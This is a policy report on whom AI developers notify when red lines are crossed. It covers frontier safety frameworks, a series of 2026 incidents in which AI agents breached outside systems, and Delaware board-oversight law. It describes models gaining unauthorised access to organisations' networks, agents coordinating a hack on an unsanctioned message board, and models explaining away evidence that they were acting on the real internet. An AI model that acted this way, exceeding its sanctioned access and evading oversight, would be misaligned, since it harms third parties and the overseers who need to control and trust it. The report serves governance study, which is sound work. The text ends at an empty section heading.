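# Whom AI companies should notify when red lines are crossed: boards, independent public bodies and governments

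## What are red lines, and what does notifying someone involve?

In AI governance, a red line is a limit set in advance on an AI system's capabilities, its actions, or how people use it. Crossing one calls for a set response, which can range from extra safeguards to a halt in development. Some red lines are in laws, and others are in the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out a developer's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

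At first, often only a few employees who have seen the test results know that a red line has been crossed. Others can't act until someone tells them. The main candidates for notification are the company's board of directors, an independent public body and national governments. The public body might be the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission; the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices; or an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

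### Capabilities, behaviours and uses

A capability threshold is a red line defined by what a model can do, whether or not anyone has made it do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Reaching the threshold breaks no rule, and Anthropic's planned response is to keep filters, access controls and security measures around such a model.

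Other red lines forbid a behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of its council on the future of AI, lists several. One is that an AI system must never break into computer systems without authorisation, even to help with a user's legitimate request.

A prohibited use restricts what people may do with an AI system, rather than what the system can do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the example of a ban on mass surveillance of public spaces. Under such a ban, nobody may deploy a system for that purpose, even if the system is capable of it.

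The three forms differ in who is likely to know of a crossing. A developer can test for a capability and monitor behaviour on its own machines, but a customer may know far more about use, and a developer that does not know how its model was used has little to report. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reporters later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use stayed within the company's red lines because a human kept the final decision.

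Writers also disagree about how absolute a red line is. Some reserve the term for non-negotiable prohibitions. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) uses it for levels of risk that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards, which is closer to how companies treat capability thresholds. The difference affects what a notice means. A model may still be fully under control when a company reports that it has reached a capability threshold, but a report that a model has broken into someone's network describes a failure.

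### Crossings, incidents and near misses

When a model reaches a capability threshold, no harm has yet occurred. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for under $50 a run. That ability was alarming before any criminal had used it. An incident is an event, such as an attack or a model acting outside its bounds and causing damage. A near miss is an event that created a real risk of an incident but did not cause one, as when a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall happens to stop it. Legislators have written narrower definitions of the events that companies must report, such as the EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident".

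Reporting systems built around incidents can miss threshold crossings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, describes incident reporting as reactive. In its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a report goes to an authority after a specific event that meets set criteria. The Forum would leave most near misses and early signals to voluntary channels, arguing that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under minor ones. Its members have an obvious interest in narrow duties, but the worry about volume is fair. The members' sharing agreement does cover "capabilities of concern", so competitors can tell each other about a dangerous capability without any duty to tell a public authority.

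The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness* (2026) treats red lines as theoretical limits and incident monitoring as the source of evidence for refining and enforcing them.

### How a crossing comes to light

Developers look for capability crossings mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. Either of two things could trigger full testing: a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure combining computing power and algorithmic improvement, or six months of accumulated refinements. In full testing, staff mapped the ways an attacker might cause harm, tested the model for the necessary skills, tried to draw out its best performance with its safety training removed, and forecast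 how much the model might improve before the next round.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether test results showed that the model was safely below the threshold. If the company could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A notice under that rule would have meant that the company could not rule out a crossing, which is a weaker claim than a finding of danger but would have come earlier.

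Version 3.4 relies even more on judgement, as Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

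Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed on whether red lines work at all. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the abstract danger behind it. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Vague red lines are a particular problem for notification because outsiders cannot tell whether a company should have given notice. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) criticised Anthropic's early thresholds because experts can easily disagree about what counts as a "significant increase" in the risk of misuse. It proposed numerical limits borrowed from other hazardous industries, where the maximum tolerated chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more ranges from one in 10,000 to one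 in 10 billion a year. But nobody can measure such small probabilities well for a new technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very broad range when a regulator wants a single limit. Developers can at least test capabilities, but capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

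Outsiders such as external evaluators, security researchers and users can also find a crossing that the developer missed or kept quiet. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the authorities a "qualified alert" if it has grounds to suspect that a model creates a specific danger across the EU. The alert may prompt the AI Office to evaluate the model, but the panel cannot itself compel access or require action.

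### Telling, asking and publishing

Notification means telling a named recipient that a model has crossed a red line. It differs from asking for approval, where the company has to wait and the recipient can refuse. Anthropic's current policy includes both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's periodic Risk Reports and decide on deployment, then promptly notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a governance role. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must give explicit approval.

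Companies often have to leave details out of what they publish because anyone can read it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the example of a company that might well publish summary results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, but could do harm by publishing the techniques that bring those capabilities out. A confidential notice can include such techniques, and it can also be sent sooner than a public report. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

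Notification also differs from routine information sharing because it goes in only one direction and happens in response to a specific event.

### How the idea developed

The UK government published its guidance on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit. It asked developers to notify the relevant government authorities when a model met a risk threshold and to tell them what mitigations they proposed. Developers were to notify the authorities again before deployment, after putting the mitigations in place and assessing the remaining risk. The government also suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds and reporting near misses. The guidance was not binding; the government presented it as a menu of practices and admitted that the "relevant authorities" might not exist yet.

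Five months later, Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared Anthropic's original policy with that menu. They considered informing government one of the practices such a policy needs in order to significantly reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy mentioned governments only once, saying that in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, the company would consult them about loosening its own restrictions so that its AI could help in defence. The passage did not cover reporting a dangerous model of Anthropic's own. IAPS asked for a specific trigger for informing government, set well below imminent catastrophe, and suggested using the company's own upper safety levels.

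In the October 2024 revision of its main safety policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed protections stronger than its baseline standard, though Pistillo and Stix pointed out that it did not say when it would do so. Version 3.4 contains no such commitment, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, so it might still notify a government.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and the number of signatories later reached twenty. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to make it possible to assess whether a model had breached them. They also agreed to share details unsuitable for publication with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This turned a British suggestion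 into a pledge by companies from several countries. The pledge did not specify what to share or when, and "as appropriate" gives each company considerable discretion. To fill this gap, Pistillo and Stix, at the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposed that AI safety institutes serve as the appointed body and that companies report precursor skills before a model reaches a red line.

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The Seoul commitments had left each company to define its own thresholds. Under the Call, governments would agree on the lines together, and these would cover behaviours and uses as well as capabilities, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*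 (2026).

No published proposal appears to name a company's board, an independent public body and national governments together as recipients of a notice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) comes closest. It proposes that safety information go to government, to other developers and to independent experts, who then advise the other two. The scheme covers reporting outside the company, so the board is not a recipient. The UK guidance mentions boards only as people who might approve the policy in advance.

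### Four purposes

What a recipient needs to know, and how soon, depends on the notice's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes the policy goal among the basic dimensions of a reporting system's design. Four goals for red-line notices recur in the literature.

One purpose of notification is to prompt a decision to stop. Someone may need to pause training, delay a release or withdraw a model, and the people running the project have strong reasons not to. For this purpose, the recipient must have the authority to order a halt and be able to use it in time. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when models approach red lines. This makes notification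 more important, because a halt now depends more on someone else knowing there is a reason for one.

Notifying someone can also allow an outside check of the developer's conclusions. The developer may have misread its test results, or interpreted them in a way that lets it launch on schedule. To check, the recipient needs independence, technical skill, and access to the model and the evidence, not just the company's conclusion.

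Notification also lets others prepare defences. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the owners of that software need time to repair them, and stopping one developer does not help for long if a rival is a few months behind. The same holds for biological weapons, where public health and security agencies would take the useful measures. IAPS based its case for telling governments on this point, arguing that some risks, above all catastrophic misuse, can't be mitigated unless governments know about them. The recipient here must be able to act outside the company, or know who can. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and this applies to every public recipient.

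The last purpose is learning across the industry, so that other developers do not repeat one company's mistake. This requires a recipient who can remove commercial secrets and pass the lesson on. It also requires companies to be candid, which can conflict with the outside check. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear that disclosures will lead to penalties or lawsuits, but a regulator who promises never to act on a report gives up much of the reason for checking it.

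## Whom have companies told when lines were crossed?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, AI companies made three prominent announcements about how dangerous a new model might be. From July 2026, they reported that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers or sent false information to public agencies. The companies chose when to make the announcements about capabilities, but news of the incidents came out in a less orderly way. Several of the affected organisations did not know about the incidents until a company told them.

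### Announcements about capability thresholds

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These are stricter filters and security measures that the company had designed for models past its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but had not concluded that it had.

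OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level in its safety framework for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could do so. In June it had warned the public that it expected coming models to reach this level, but not that ChatGPT agent would be one of them.

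Government testers had access to both systems before the public did. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Opus 4, and the UK institute tested the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. Anthropic lists both institutes among the organisations that have evaluated its models, along with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. But early access is weaker than notification, because a tester may learn a good deal about a model without hearing that its developer thinks it may have crossed a threshold. Opus 4 was the first model covered by Anthropic's 2024 promise to notify a US government entity, but Anthropic didn't name an agency, so outsiders can't easily check whether it kept the promise.

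The case of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was different because Anthropic held the model back. Before criminals could get anything like it, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model itself so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It also said that it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required it to restrict the release, so the most consequential of the three warnings rested on the company's judgement rather than on a threshold it had declared in advance.

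All three announcements coincided with a model launch, so their dates don't show how long staff had known what each model could do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the hack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activity leading up to the breach to May, the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Both companies publicly disclosed the incident, OpenAI on 21 July.

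OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The brief also reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU AI Office later found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

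OpenAI then engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on a separate study of how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It described agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. A statement at the front said that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions.

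That is more access than most companies give outsiders after an embarrassing failure, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, gives that period as 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents used the board. Any warning signs in May fell outside it, so the investigation could show much more about what the agents did that week than about whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. GovAI credits the voluntary investigations of this and other incidents with concrete lessons, but thinks their limited scope left important questions open.

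### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to search their records. Anthropic began its search two days later, on Thursday 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff found worrying transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, in a search covering 141,006 test runs, they had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

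On Monday 27 July, Anthropic contacted the three organisations and Irregular, the firm whose test environments the models had been using. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed an intruder. Anthropic published its account on 30 July while it was still trying to reach the third organisation, which the account did not name.

In July, Anthropic published its account a week after it started looking, before it had finished its analysis. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had wrongly but understandably believed they were in a simulation. In September, after closer study, it retracted that description and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about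 what a model believed based on what the model had written, and that its first analysis was thin because it had wanted to disclose quickly. The retraction changed the explanation, which a company can correct later, but not the facts a victim would need in order to respond.

The first search had also missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. According to the September account, Anthropic had notified all the affected parties. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allows staff to share confidential information. These terms provide for a much larger undertaking than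 the six days at OpenAI.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Proposals normally treat an AI safety institute as a body that companies should notify, but here the institute saw the incident first-hand and announced it.

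### Google's seven weeks

Irregular had also tested models from other companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests, and that it regards the breaches as a single issue. Anthropic says it also notified Irregular. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

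The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) that Google had decided it did not need to tell the public about the hacks. The company confirmed them in mid-September, and Fischer and Presta write that it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google probably broke no US rule by waiting. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), the Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella found no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

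Google's case is unusually easy to compare with Anthropic's, because both companies learned in the same month of intrusions during tests built by the same vendor. Anthropic published within a week of finding out, while Google waited about seven weeks and then answered a reporter's question. The incidents were not identical, and Google may have thought its own were minor, but such a wide gap suggests that timing depended mostly on who was deciding.

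### OpenAI and the Australian inbox

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. The fullest account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

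OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the model had reached patient-level records or personal information.

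Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before the agency's security team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The team told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The agency first asked OpenAI for details a week later, on 22 September. Both dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relies on Guardian reporting. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI's email.

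The government was responsible for some of that delay, but OpenAI's choice of channel made it likely. When someone emails a vulnerability report to an inbox for such reports, a technician checks whether the flaw is real. A reader could not have known from the address or subject line that an American company's AI had broken into a government system, or that the prime minister might want to know.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. Officials in Canberra had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Albanese complained the company had taken too long. On 29 September, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response. It said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account after completing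 its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese accepted the apology and, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), said the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI also agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee.

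OpenAI waited so that it could give a full account, which is a respectable reason, but for a month the agency responsible for the portal did not know about its security flaw. Anthropic did the opposite in July, when it told people early and then had to revise its interpretation.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic next disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, when it was supposed to be filling in a practice copy of the form. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic also disclosed that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website on 18 July and suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

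Anthropic discovered both incidents in late September. It told the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October, the State Department on Thursday and the White House's AI task force on Friday, and published a report that evening. The order is sensible, with the affected agencies first and the public last. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates for the State Department and the task force, and also reports the task force's demand that companies disclose such incidents immediately.

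Once a company has notified a public agency, it no longer controls when the news becomes public. Anthropic's report left out the agencies' names, as some of the affected parties had asked, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The names became public anyway. A State Department official described the visa applications to reporters, and the Philadelphia police issued their own statement before Anthropic had published anything, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) shows.

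Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic called. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to a detective. The authorities still criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

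That criticism conflates two delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the Philadelphia case to argue that incidents like this have several separate timelines. For roughly ten weeks, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. It called the police one to two weeks after finding out.

### Three intervals

The table splits each incident's delay in the same way, into the time from the event to its detection by the developer, from detection to notification of the affected organisation, and from notification to publication. The figures are approximate where the dates give only a month or part of one.

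| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication | Longest delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 13 days from the start of the main attack to OpenAI's disclosure | Included at left | Included at left | Cannot be separated | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Up to 3–4 months | 3 days | 3 days | Detection | Anthropic |
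| Anthropic, fourth incident | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks to publication | Included at left | Detection | Anthropic |
| Google and three companies | 2–3 months | About 7 weeks to publication | Included at left | Detection, narrowly | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI and Australia | 54 days | 29 days | 13 days | Detection | The prime minister |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | 4–5 months for the first, 1–2 months for the rest | 1–2 weeks | 1 day | Detection | Anthropic, then a State Department official |
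| Anthropic and Philadelphia | About 10 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 2 days | Detection | The police |

Detection was the longest delay in every case where the dates allow a comparison. This was true even in Australia, where nearly all the public criticism was about the month OpenAI waited before reporting the incident. The criticism was deserved, because OpenAI could have cut that month to a day by sending an email. But if OpenAI had written to the Australian government on 12 August, the portal would still have been open to the same attack for almost eight weeks. In Philadelphia, instant notification would have shortened a delay of nearly twelve weeks by a week or two.

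A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't shorten the longest delay, which is between the incident and its discovery, or push the company to look for incidents. Slow detection was partly a choice. Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that its monitoring work had missed third-party evaluations above all. When it did search, it took two days to find three incidents, though the evidence had been in its files since April.

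One company's public disclosure also helped others detect incidents sooner. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing older runs after the same incident. Irregular's warning reached Google within days of Anthropic's search. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and a regulator in July, and the regulator had kept quiet, several of these organisations might still not know. Nobody planned this, but it is the clearest benefit of disclosure in the record.

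The table is biased because it can include only incidents that somebody disclosed. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The delays would be longer if the table also included incidents that no one has looked for, or that a company has found and judged too minor to mention.

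### Which cases crossed a declared red line?

Companies have clearly acted on a red line they had declared in advance in two cases, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. In both, the company said only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the line. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed its developer, Anthropic, more than either of these models did, but Anthropic says its policy did not require it to restrict the release.

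The incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026 were all actions that models took, not cases of a model reaching a declared capability threshold. The break-ins at Hugging Face, in Australia, at Google's three companies and in Anthropic's tests all fit the World Economic Forum's proposed red line against unauthorised access to computer systems, but that proposal was not binding. The visa applications and the murder tip don't fit it, because the models used forms that anyone could fill in. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a "control incident", the term in US federal guidance for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits. Federal agencies published that definition in October, after Anthropic had reported the case.

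Legal definitions gave little guidance either. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in US state law. They also conclude that it is arguable whether the Hugging Face hack counted as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, though OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office anyway.

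## Why tell the company's board?

The legal definitions that left it unclear whether companies had to report many of the 2026 incidents apply to reports that leave the company. Managers can tell their own directors about an incident without settling whether it meets a definition, and directors have powers that no outside recipient can match. The law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, puts a company's business under the direction of its board. In one meeting, the directors can order a pause in training, pay for better security or dismiss the chief executive. A regulator usually needs legal grounds for an order and has to follow a procedure to issue it.

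Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so staff can also show them confidential details, such as the techniques that draw out a dangerous capability or the exact flaw that a model used to break into a network.

A board can order managers to tell the people who can repair a hospital's software or prepare a public health agency for a new pathogen, which the board can't do itself. This matters most when managers would rather wait. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told anyone in Australia. A director who heard about it in August could have asked who in the Australian government had been told.

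A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Delaying one model would probably provoke less resistance than removing a founder, but no frontier developer's board is publicly known to have delayed one against its managers' wishes.

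### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law already calls for news of serious danger to reach directors. The rule comes from a case about Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. He added that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

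Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said that directors break it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either counts as bad faith, so a company's charter cannot excuse the directors from paying damages.

For years, shareholders almost never got such a claim past the first hearing. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination in the plants, but the board's minutes showed no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. Blue Bell replied that it had food safety manuals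 and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show any effort by the board itself to monitor a risk the court called "mission critical", and let the case proceed.

That part of the ruling bears directly on AI companies, because it means that dealing with a regulator doesn't replace telling the board.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee, which focused on financial risk, but no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the directors, mostly at their own discretion and often to reassure them. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both kinds of claim to proceed: that the board had set up no system for safety reports, and that it had then treated the first crash as a public relations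 problem instead of a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings came before trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers have an oversight duty too. Executives who see a serious warning sign within their area of responsibility must deal with it or report it upwards. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to a legal duty to notify the board.

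### How far the duty reaches AI developers

Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent) and OpenAI's operating company are all Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rule does not bind its directors.

The rule probably applies more strongly to Anthropic and OpenAI than to Alphabet. The Supreme Court stressed that Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to the company's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models in much the same way. Alphabet also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a video site, so its directors could more plausibly argue that model safety is one risk among many.

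Delaware courts are also much more willing to act when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter government networks. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack was discovered. The court thought the reporting was poor but saw no bad faith and no violation of law by the company. Developing a model that reaches a capability threshold breaks no law either, so directors who never heard about it might also escape liability.

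New AI laws narrow that gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. If it is illegal for a company to ignore its own threshold, a board with no way of learning that this has happened looks more like Blue Bell's than SolarWinds's. No Delaware court appears to have decided such a case.

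Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so even a successful claim would compensate only the company. The victims of a pandemic or a hacked agency cannot sue under the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, but only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce that requirement. The rule therefore gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system but gives the public no way to check that they use it.

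### How the news travels inside three companies

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a deployment decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. In an earlier version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic promised to give the Trust the decision, the report on safeguards and any feedback before deployment. Notice before deployment gives the recipient a chance to object, but even prompt notice after a decision may come too late to stop a release.

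Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's process has more stages. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges how capable the model is, reviews a second report on safeguards, and recommends next steps to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

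Anthropic promises to inform its board, but does not set out how the directors could overrule a decision, except when the case for going ahead relies on rivals' models and so needs the board's approval. OpenAI's directors have an explicit power to overrule decisions, but may have to ask for the information first. Stelling and colleagues also found no commitment to alert anyone if a model reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

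Google DeepMind has published the least. In early 2025 it named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might approve its response when a model neared a threshold. In the later version that Stelling and colleagues examined, it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An outsider cannot tell from this whether news of a crossing would reach Alphabet's directors, who can overrule Google's managers.

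### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust to keep commercial pressure from dominating its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The Trust cannot order a pause itself. If the trustees thought the chief executive had released a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace some of them and wait for the new majority to do so. That may work for a company drifting away from its mission over several years, but it is slow when customers are already using the model.

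In October 2026 the Trust did not have its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven board seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so if the board had split evenly over whether to reverse one of his deployment decisions, he would have settled the matter himself.

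After the share sale, the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't see all the conditions under which the trustees might lose their authority.

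### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

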